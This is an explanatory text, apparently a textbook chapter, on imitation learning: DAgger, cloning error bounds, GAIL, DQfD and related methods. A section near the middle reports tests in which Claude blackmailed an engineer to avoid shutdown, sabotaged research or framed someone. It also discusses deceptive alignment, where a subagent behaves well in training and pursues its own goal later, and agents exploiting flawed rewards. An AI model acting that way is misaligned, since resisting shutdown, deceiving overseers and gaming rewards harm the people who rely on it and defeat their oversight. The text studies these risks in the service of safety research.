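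1. Collect ordinary demonstrations and clone them.
2. Run the cloned policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those states. These answers are only recorded, and the imitator keeps control.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

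In the first rounds, the demonstrator can also take control part of the time, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with useless states.

The benefit depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. An imitator with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$. With a 1% error rate, 100 steps and $u = 3$, this bound is 3, compared with 100 for cloning. But if the demonstrator can't recover from a mistake, such as driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

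Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in the states it visits as the best single policy could have done on all the collected data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the episode length. This does not guarantee a low error rate, because even the best single policy may be too simple to give the right answer in all the collected states.

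Their main test was the racing game that Bagnell describes, *Super Tux Kart*. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. The cloned driver did not improve with more data, because the extra laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings included no examples of jumping over an obstacle from right next to it.

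The game took five steering decisions per second, so 15 laps come to about 50 minutes of labels. The Mario experiment used 100,000 labels, which would take a person more than five hours at that rate. Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the demonstrator instead of a person.

Labelling can also be harder than demonstrating, because the person has to keep choosing steering angles for a car that does not respond to them. A real car or robot would also have to run its early, unreliable policies to collect the states to be labelled. Gammelli and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent asks for a label only when its confidence falls below a threshold. This needs fewer labels but misses the states where the agent is confidently wrong.

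### When longer episodes need no extra demonstrations

For years, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the choice of loss function changes the picture. Suppose the engineer chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies using $n$ demonstrations, and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and $R$. When the training loss is the number of wrong actions, the guaranteed gap between demonstrator and imitator is, up to a constant,

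$$\frac{R\,T\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}, \qquad\text{while with log loss it is}\qquad \frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The episode length no longer appears in the bound. Log loss is suited to this because the log-probabilities of the actions in an episode add up to the log-probability of reproducing all of them. If the log loss summed over an episode averages 0.05, the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the episode is at most 5%, however many steps there are, so it can lose at most 5% of $R$.

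This is consistent with the earlier example. An imitator with a 1% chance of error at every step has a summed log loss of about 1 over 100 steps, which is too large to guarantee anything. The new result concerns how much data it takes to make that sum small. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, and training with log loss can use them all to reduce the error per step. Foster and colleagues show that for squared error and several other common losses, the guaranteed error per step need not shrink as demonstrations get longer.

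The result has conditions:

- The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own policy.
- The total reward must stay within the same range as episodes get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the gap grows in proportion to length, which is still better than quadratic.
- The same policy must apply at every step. If the engineer trains a separate policy for each step, there is more to learn in longer episodes and the factor $T$ returns.
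- The demonstrator must be deterministic. For one who acts randomly, with $R = T$, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length.

Under the first condition, and without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no method that questions the demonstrator during training can improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. But Bagnell considers that condition far too strict in general. The racing game did not obviously meet it. The driver was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which could keep a kart on the track but could hardly reproduce every decision a person makes. Ross and colleagues also trained it with squared error rather than log loss. So the kart's failures are consistent with the new theory, and DAgger remains useful when the policy is too simple to copy the demonstrator exactly.

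Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the episode length while keeping the reward on the same scale. With the same number of demonstrations, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse, and in the Atari game they made it slightly better. In simplified experiments on text generation, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

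### Continuous actions

The argument from log loss requires the imitator to have a good chance of choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is possible when the action is a button press or a word, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so the imitator will almost always be slightly off.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with episode length. For example, if an error grows by 10% per step, 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own.

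The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has its own demonstrator, who keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but would not imitate either demonstrator. A smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the demonstrations well must therefore make at least one system unstable. The result applies to every training method that uses only recorded demonstrations.

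In stable systems, there are several ways to limit accumulated error. One is action chunking, in which the policy executes a short sequence of actions before observing the state again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. In a simulation of a difficult stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy accumulated less error than cloning with squared error, and that chunks of four or eight actions reduced it further. But over the full episode, all the learned policies did worse than taking no action.

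Simple cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states around the usual path, even in some systems that are unstable when left alone. A demonstrator can provide this spread by deliberately making small mistakes and correcting them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

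The exponential result is a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its imitator did not get worse over longer episodes. Engineers therefore need to test how errors grow in their own system.

### Matching occupancy measures

Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of driving across a city quickly. A policy trained by behavioural cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction, while a learned reward might favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also helps at junctions the demonstrator never visited.

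Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Methods therefore add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy methods, for instance, choose the reward that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the demonstrations show.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that this search is closely related to matching occupancy measures. Leaving out a term that encourages randomness, the problem is

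$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r}\; \sum_{s,a}\bigl[\mu_E(s,a) - \mu_\pi(s,a)\bigr]\,r(s,a),$$

where $\mu_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $\mu_\pi$ the imitator's. The inner step finds the reward on which the demonstrator most outperforms the imitator, by giving high reward to whatever the imitator does too rarely. The outer step trains the imitator to close the gap. If any reward is allowed, the gap disappears only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

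An exact match to a finite set of recordings would be a mistake, because it would forbid every state that happens not to be in them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, makes a softer comparison using a classifier. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the imitator and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier to estimate $D(s,a)$, the probability that a given state and action came from the imitator rather than the demonstrator.
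3. Use $-\ln D(s,a)$ as the reward for a small step of reinforcement learning.

With equal amounts of data from each, the best classifier is $D = \mu_\pi/(\mu_\pi + \mu_E)$. If the imitator takes an action in some state three times as often as the demonstrator, then $D = 0.75$ and the reward is 0.29. If the imitator takes the action a third as often, then $D = 0.25$ and the reward is 1.39, so training makes the action more common. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, again with a term for randomness. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them.

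Matching occupancy measures deals with compounding errors because a policy that drifts off the road visits states the demonstrator does not, and loses reward for it. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) derives bounds on the loss that grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for cloning but only as $1/(1-\gamma)$ for GAIL. With a discount factor of 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100. They multiply different measures of training error, so GAIL is not necessarily 100 times better.

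GAIL needs no further help from the demonstrator, because the recordings provide samples of $\mu_E$. It does have to run the imitator, because estimating $\mu_\pi$ requires knowing where the imitator's actions lead. This takes either a good model of the environment or many trials in it. Trials are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real robot they take time and can cause damage.

GAIL also does not produce a reusable reward, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. Once the imitator matches the demonstrator, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

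### Improving a cloned robot policy

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy saves few trials in practice, and the policy often gets worse at first. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward is still random when training begins, so training on it changes a good policy in arbitrary ways. They propose deriving the initial reward from the cloned policy as well.

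This works because of a link between policies and rewards. Suppose the demonstrator chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. Then, with suitable units for the reward,

$$\ln \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ measures how promising state $s$ is. The last two terms are a potential-based bonus of the kind that Ng and colleagues proved harmless. So the log-probability of an action under the demonstrator's policy can stand in for the unknown reward, and a cloned policy provides an estimate of it.

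In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to pi-0.5, a large robot model that they had first trained on demonstrations. They froze the model, trained a small second policy and averaged the two policies' actions. The learned reward was positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in familiar states and zero in unfamiliar states. They also penalised the small policy for departing from its cloned starting point.

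The method reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks. The largest gain was in threading, a precise insertion task, where success rose from 14% to 92%. On the sixth task, a long assembly problem, the method made little progress, but the other methods tested lost some of the ability pi-0.5 already had.

Scherer and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on pushing a cube along a marked track. After 50,000 steps of practice, or about 28 minutes, it succeeded nearly every time. After training on 50,000 additional steps of human demonstration, pi-0.5 succeeded only about 50% of the time. Each figure comes from 25 test episodes, so the 50% could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

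In the simulated tasks, a success signal from the environment ended each episode, so the agent had some information beyond the demonstrations. The method also depends on good demonstrations, because the learned reward encourages hesitation if the demonstrator hesitates.

### What to measure before adding reward

An engineer who later adds reward often starts with the imitator and uses it as the reference policy, so its errors carry over. The easiest check is held-out likelihood, the average log-probability of demonstrated actions that were not in the training data. The best possible score is usually below zero because demonstrators vary, and in the four-action example it is −0.90. This check can reveal overfitting, but it covers only states the demonstrator reached.

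Next, the engineer runs the imitator and measures its return. Testing episodes of different lengths helps to detect compounding errors. If doubling the length doubles the loss, errors are probably not compounding, while a fourfold increase suggests that they are. The engineer can also ask the demonstrator to label a sample of the states the imitator reached, as in one round of DAgger. A much higher error rate on these states than on held-out demonstrations is direct evidence of covariate shift.

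Both averages can hide rare events. Suppose an imitator in the four-action example picks D, the harmful action, 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, and keeps the other actions in the same proportions to one another. Its held-out score falls only from −0.90 to −0.91. Its true return falls from 1.50 to 0.99, but there is a 37% chance that D will not occur in 100 test runs, and those runs would then look as good as the demonstrator's. If the measured reward leaves out the harm, as the proxy in the example does, even a million runs would not show a drop.

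An engineer therefore needs to count rare harmful actions separately. Showing with 95% confidence that D occurs less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 independent trials in which D never occurs. Reading the probability of D directly from the policy, which here is 1%, is often quicker. In a larger task, the engineer can do this in many states, including ones chosen because a mistake there would be serious. This works only for harmful actions that someone has thought to look for.

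## Deciding whether imitation alone is enough

An engineer whose imitator passes these checks can choose not to train it on reward. In the four-action example, this choice gives up half of the best possible return but avoids a policy that always picks D. In practice, engineers do not know the trade-off in advance, so they have to judge how badly an imitator could behave and how much performance they would give up by not training it on reward.

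### Could an imitator cause a catastrophe?

Many researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control of the world and then cause or allow human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained only to imitate people would very probably not do this. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. Taking control and letting humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of people, which an advanced imitator should not produce.

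Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward, which they consider a real extinction risk. Their claim about imitators doesn't cover most chatbots, because developers train them on reward after the imitation stage. It also doesn't cover agents that maximise reward with a penalty for departing from an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard can fail when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor.

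An imitator can be almost indistinguishable from people and still do inhuman things fairly often. Suppose that in 5% of its episodes an imitator does something no person would do, and that it otherwise behaves exactly like a person. A judge sees one episode, which is equally likely to come from the imitator or from a person. Even the best possible judge will identify the source correctly only 52.5% of the time.

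Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to amount to a takeover, though. A takeover would need a long series of un-humanlike actions serving the same end. Random errors would not produce such a series, so something would have to coordinate the actions. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that something might. They restate each argument in their own words and note that not all of the original writers think the outcome is likely.

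The main argument also has a gap. Nobody has ever been able to dominate everyone else, so we cannot learn from history what people would do with that ability, and some would surely use it. This hardly matters for an imitator with the skills of one ordinary person, which would never gain that ability, but it matters more for a language model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train such a model to predict every kind of person in its training text. The model could combine the knowledge of many specialists, and its operators could run thousands of fast copies. No person has ever had those abilities together, so human history is a weaker guide to what the model would do. However, rival systems with similar abilities would limit what any one of them could achieve.

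### Would it plan better than people do?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator trained on skilful human behaviour might therefore learn the simpler rule. In a similar situation, it would then pursue X by the best available means, which might include taking control of anything that could interfere.

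Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data, because nobody has ever pursued a goal that thoroughly. A person may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but does not seize the world's resources to make sure it gets finished. An imitator could in principle follow the human rule in most contexts and the optimal rule in a few, but that would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the whole dataset.

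This reply depends on the imitator being accurate in new situations. Neural networks often seem to learn a general rule before its exceptions, so a network might learn to plan before it learned all the limits of human planning. Behaviour cloning makes that stage less dangerous, since the half-trained network never acts, but the network may never learn some of the exceptions. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced algorithm will correct a nearly right explanation whenever a small change makes it fit better. That works where the data include cases on which the original and corrected explanations differ. There are plenty of everyday examples of people pursuing goals half-heartedly, but very few of someone in the position of a software agent with access to a company's servers.

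Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the related point in a 2023 Twitter post that if an imitator can simulate a person reasoning from goals to actions, it must contain the ability to reason that way. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, this internal planner then finds that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. They reply partly as they do to Krueger, that an imitator needs to simulate only the limited planning that humans do. This part of the reply also depends on the imitation being accurate.

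A planner has to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money, the planner returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made until something presses the keys. Inside an imitator, that list is only an intermediate result that helps predict what a person would type. An imitator that controls a real keyboard will carry out the plan only when it predicts that the person would. This is good reason to doubt that the planner would act for its own ends, but the imitator could still carry out a harmful plan that a person would have carried out.

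In Gwern Branwen's short story *It looks like you're trying to take over the world* (2022), an imitator of text infers that its recent output belongs to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story to its expected end. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors do not know how to take over the real world.

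This argument is persuasive about extinction, provided the imitator stays at the author's level in a situation no author has faced. It is less reassuring about smaller crimes, which authors understand well. The premise also looks less far-fetched given the tests in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), where Anthropic's language model, Claude, could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its training text. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These models had also been trained with reward, so the tests are only indirect evidence about pure imitators.

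### Goals that arise inside the imitator

Predicting people well may require choosing what to think about. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that the part of a predictor making those choices would have the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world's resources would help with most goals, so this part, which Cohen and Hutter call the subagent, might try to gain that control.

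They begin by noting that an accurate next prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main reply concerns what the subagent would have to believe. Two models of its situation fit everything that has happened to it:

- In the simple model, its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out.
- In the complex model, its choices change the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world.

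The complex model needs an extra component that links the subagent's choices to the world, although the subagent has never observed such a link. Detailed knowledge of the Earth does not supply the link, because it describes only what actually happens. To compare its options, the subagent also has to predict the effects of choices it never makes. A computation could in principle affect the outside world through a hardware fault, but computers are built to prevent this, and a subagent that believes the simple model has no reason to look for such an effect.

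This reply depends on the calculation being isolated from its own consequences, but not on the imitator being accurate in new situations. Behaviour cloning on fixed recordings is reasonably well isolated in this way. In DAgger and GAIL, the imitator's actions determine which states it sees next, so its outputs visibly affect something outside the calculation. The reply is therefore weaker for those methods, and weaker still once training on reward begins.

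Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, proposed a different route in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). An ideal predictor considers every explanation of its data, however odd. In one explanation, intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor will give this explanation weight, and by luck they have matched human behaviour so far. At a well-chosen moment they broadcast a "mistake" designed to give them influence over our world, and a predictor that relies on this explanation reproduces the mistake.

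Cohen and Hutter reply that there is always a shorter explanation. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds, then pick the right place in it to copy. The shorter explanation is that the data came directly from one of those worlds, without the beings. In the standard idealised predictor, each extra bit of description halves an explanation's starting weight, so 20 extra bits cut it to about a millionth. Both explanations fit the past equally well, so more data would not change the ratio of their weights.

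The same fact means that data can never rule out the beings, so the reply rests entirely on simplicity. The reply does not assume accuracy in new situations, but if it succeeds, it gives a reason to expect that accuracy. How well it applies to neural networks is uncertain, because they do not list explanations and weigh them by length.

The best known of the six is deceptive alignment, described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Here the subagent has its own long-term goal and understands that if it predicts badly, training will alter it. It therefore imitates people well during training and pursues its goal once people start using the system. Held-out demonstrations would not reveal the problem, because the subagent would pass every test that looked like training.

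Cohen and Hutter observe that the original examples involve reinforcement learning rather than imitation. They also doubt that a subagent inside an imitator would come to believe that it lives on a computer on Earth and will later be deployed, when its only use is to improve the next prediction. Finally, they argue that the subagent's goals and plans should decay as training continues. Its only useful job during training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, and a constant "yes" would do that just as well. Each update adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions, with no pressure to preserve the subagent's goals or plans. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then gradually loses its ability with music if training continues on pictures alone.

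This reply to deceptive alignment avoids begging the question because it does not assume accuracy in new situations. But it does depend on the network's design and, presumably, on training lasting long enough for the decay to happen. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated when the imitator and the subagent share parameters. Of their six replies, this one seems to me the least secure, and it is the hardest to check from behaviour alone.

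### How far good examples carry over

A product should do much more than avoid causing extinction. People lie, threaten one another and seek power, and a model that imitates human text can learn to do the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that a prompt tends to bring out a particular human "persona", and that ensuring such a system behaves well in every context is an open problem.

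The obvious remedy is to choose better demonstrations. Language models are a good place to test this, because fine-tuning a model on example conversations is behaviour cloning applied to text. Kutasov and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples, measuring the size of each set in tokens (words or pieces of words).

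| Examples used for fine-tuning | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI declines a similar temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI declined the temptation to misbehave in every example in the top row, so an exact imitator would never have misbehaved. The model trained on them still misbehaved in 15% of cases that closely resembled them. In many of the examples, the AI had ignored the chance to misbehave, which is consistent with many rules, including "stick to the assigned task". An explanation of why blackmail is wrong excludes most of those rules. This may be why the reasoning helped so much, although Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully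 understand why their methods work.

The quality of the advice also mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

Training on the advice data also carried over best to a separate, broader set of automated tests. Training on imitations of the original test carried over less well. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such imitations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Developers who train on imitations of a test therefore lose a way of detecting the problem without removing much of it.

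A model can also learn from descriptions of good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reward training aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The company trained one model on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose well, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reward training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on the extra documents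 usually behaved alike, and on tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different documents and different reward training afterwards. Still, improvement on questions that resemble the training data is poor evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly says that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

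Filtering out bad demonstrations is not a reliable fix either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini model had picked up from fine-tuning on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts and their answers left both habits in place, but keeping the prompts and using a different model's answers removed them. In those cases, the choice of demonstrator mattered more than the choice of examples. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that even examples that pass a safety screen can make a model misbehave.

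An engineer who relies on imitation alone still needs to test the imitator in situations unlike the demonstrations. It helps to keep some of those tests out of training and to rerun them whenever the demonstrator changes.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

The case against relying on imitation alone is mostly about performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source. It says that when imitators have beaten people, this was mainly because they repeated human action sequences faster and more consistently. It adds that recorded actions may reveal little of the planning or intuition behind them. It concludes that imitation is unlikely to stay competitive in the long run, but might produce useful research assistants in the meantime.

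An exact copy of one person can't outperform that person. With many demonstrators, an engineer can sometimes build an imitator that outperforms the average demonstrator without using any reward. Suppose that on every case 60% of doctors choose the right treatment, and the other 40% make a variety of mistakes. An imitator that copies a randomly chosen doctor is right 60% of the time. One that always picks the most common treatment is right every time, and it only prescribes treatments that some doctors would choose. This method fails where most doctors make the same mistake, or where the most common choice is not the best one, as in the four-action example.

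A model trained on many people can also combine knowledge that no single person has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people it copies, and proposes asking a model for predictions instead. For example, an engineer might ask what a research team would write after ten more years of work. The answer could go beyond anything in the training data, but not beyond what some conceivable human could produce. An imitator's accuracy is also hardest to check in situations like this one, for which there are no recordings.

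*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a reward-maximising agent that learns alongside a human mentor and judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible. To estimate whether a 99% pessimistic agent would beat its mentor, the paper asks how often people miss patterns that, on the evidence available to them, are 99% likely to be real. Its hesitant answer is "very often". That seems right for tasks with more data than a person can take in, such as scheduling power stations, but it is less obvious for tasks such as folding laundry.

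Results from later systems broadly match the prediction that imitation alone would fall behind, but few test whether the demonstrator's skill limits imitation. AlphaGo's designers needed reinforcement learning to beat the best human players. Reward training also greatly improved the grasping robot, but its cloned policy may have been well below its demonstrator, in which case part of the gain came from fixing poor imitation. The strongest language models don't test this cleanly because their developers use both methods.

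Two shortfalls are worth measuring separately. The first is the gap between the imitator and the demonstrator, which better demonstrations or DAgger may close without a hand-written reward. More of the same data may not be enough, as Scherer and colleagues found with their cube-pushing robot. The second is the gap between the demonstrator and the best achievable performance. If a human operator succeeds on 99% of attempts, reward can add at most one percentage point to the success rate, and a flawed proxy could easily lower it by more than that. If the operator succeeds on 60%, reward could add up to 40 points, so stopping at imitation is much harder to justify.

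## Adding reward to demonstrations in games and robotics

If the demonstrator performs well below the best achievable level, an engineer can train the imitator on reward while still using the demonstrations. The simplest way is to add a cloning loss to the reinforcement learning objective. The methods below differ mainly in which states the cloning loss covers and how its weight changes during training.

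### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) combines demonstrations with reward in Atari video games. Its method, DQfD, builds on Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$ and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

DQfD first trains the network on demonstrations alone, including the rewards the demonstrator received. It minimises the sum of four losses:

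$$J = J_1 + J_{10} + J_E + 10^{-5} J_{L2}.$$

The one-step loss $J_1$ compares each estimate with what happened next:

$$J_1 = \bigl[r + \gamma\, Q'(s', a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]^2.$$

Here $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate in the next state $s'$, and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that provides a steadier target. $J_{10}$ is the same comparison over ten steps of recorded rewards, so a reward late in a demonstration quickly affects the estimates for earlier states. $J_{L2}$ penalises large network weights, which limits overfitting. $J_E$ is the cloning loss.

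Without $J_E$, this training tends to overrate actions that nobody tried. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, and a recording usually shows only one of them in each state. Suppose the other 17 are all worth 1, and the network's estimates for them are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 17 estimates will average about 2.8. Because $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate, this error enters the target and spreads back to earlier states. An agent playing the game would try the overrated action and learn its value, but an agent training only on a fixed set of recordings can't.

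The cloning loss keeps these estimates down:

$$J_E = \max_a \bigl[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\bigr] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, and the estimates are 2.0 for jumping, 2.3 for moving left and 1.0 for firing. After adding the margins, the highest value is 3.1, for moving left, so the loss is 1.1. It falls to zero once jumping leads every other action by at least 0.8.

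After 750,000 updates on the demonstrations, the DQfD agent starts to play and also learns from its own experience. It never discards the demonstrations, and it continues to apply the cloning loss, but only to them.

In the four-action example, suppose the recordings contain A, B and C in the proportions 60:30:10, and a table holds the estimates. Pre-training with this penalty converges to estimates of about 1.25 for A, 2.42 for B and 0.25 for C. The cloning loss favours A because it is more common, but B's higher reward outweighs this, so the agent always picks B and earns twice the demonstrator's return.

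Then the DQfD agent starts to play. It chooses a random action 1% of the time, so in this example it tries D about once in 400 decisions, 25 times as often as the demonstrator did. Once it has received D's proxy reward of 10, the cloning loss has little effect. If half the training samples are demonstrations and half are tries of D, the agent's estimate for D settles at 9.75, and it switches to D.

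### What the demonstrations added in Atari games

Hester and colleagues chose 42 games at random and recorded one person playing each between three and twelve times. They compared DQfD with a similar Q-learning agent without demonstrations, and with a network trained only to predict the person's actions.

DQfD scored higher than the agent without demonstrations over the first million steps on 41 of the 42 games, and that agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation on 39 games and the best human demonstration on only 14.

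| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | No demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

The demonstrations helped most where rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that explores at random almost never scores, so it has almost no reward to learn from. In the hardest games, DQfD used the demonstrations more often as training went on, because they became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

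Demonstrations helped in fewer games over the long run. Over each agent's best stretch of three million steps, the agent without demonstrations scored higher than DQfD in 22 of the 42 games, though often only slightly. In *Video Pinball* it scored five times as much as DQfD.

*Road Runner* is the most relevant game for safety. Hester and colleagues note that agents usually reach superhuman scores in it through an exploit that looks very different from human play. DQfD ended with nearly the same score as the agent without demonstrations, so it probably found the exploit too. This may be harmless in a game, where the score is the goal, but it suggests that a cloning loss on a few thousand recorded decisions will not stop an agent from finding a similar exploit in a flawed proxy reward.

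Earlier Atari agents trained on rewards capped at 1, a flawed proxy for the game score because a reward of 25,000 in *Private Eye* counted the same as one of 10. Hester and colleagues instead used the logarithm of one plus the reward, which turns those two rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4.

Tests on two games also covered simpler ways of using the same recordings. Methods that only put the demonstrations into the replay buffer did much worse than those that also had a cloning loss.

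### Cloning terms for continuous actions

Q-learning compares the estimated values of every action, which is impractical when an action is a set of joint movements. Robot controllers therefore often use actor–critic methods. The critic is a network that estimates action values, and the actor is a policy trained to choose actions with higher estimates.

TD3+BC adds behaviour cloning to an actor–critic method called TD3. Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, credit it to Fujimoto and Gu, who published it in 2021 for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards. Its actor maximises

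$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \bigl(\pi(s)-a\bigr)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average } |Q|}.$$

The first term favours actions to which the critic assigns high values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. Here $\alpha$ multiplies the value term, so a larger $\alpha$ means weaker imitation. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between the terms the same if every reward is multiplied by ten.

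The squared penalty is very small for small departures, so the actor always moves some way in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate. Suppose the estimate rises by 10% of its average size for each unit of action. With the usual $\alpha$ of 2.5, the actor's objective is highest at a departure of $2.5 \times 0.1 / 2 = 0.125$ units, whether or not the estimate is correct.

DAPG, the method with a fading imitation term that Mu and Su describe, trains the policy directly. It increases the probability of actions with a high advantage $A(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In training round $k$, it adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

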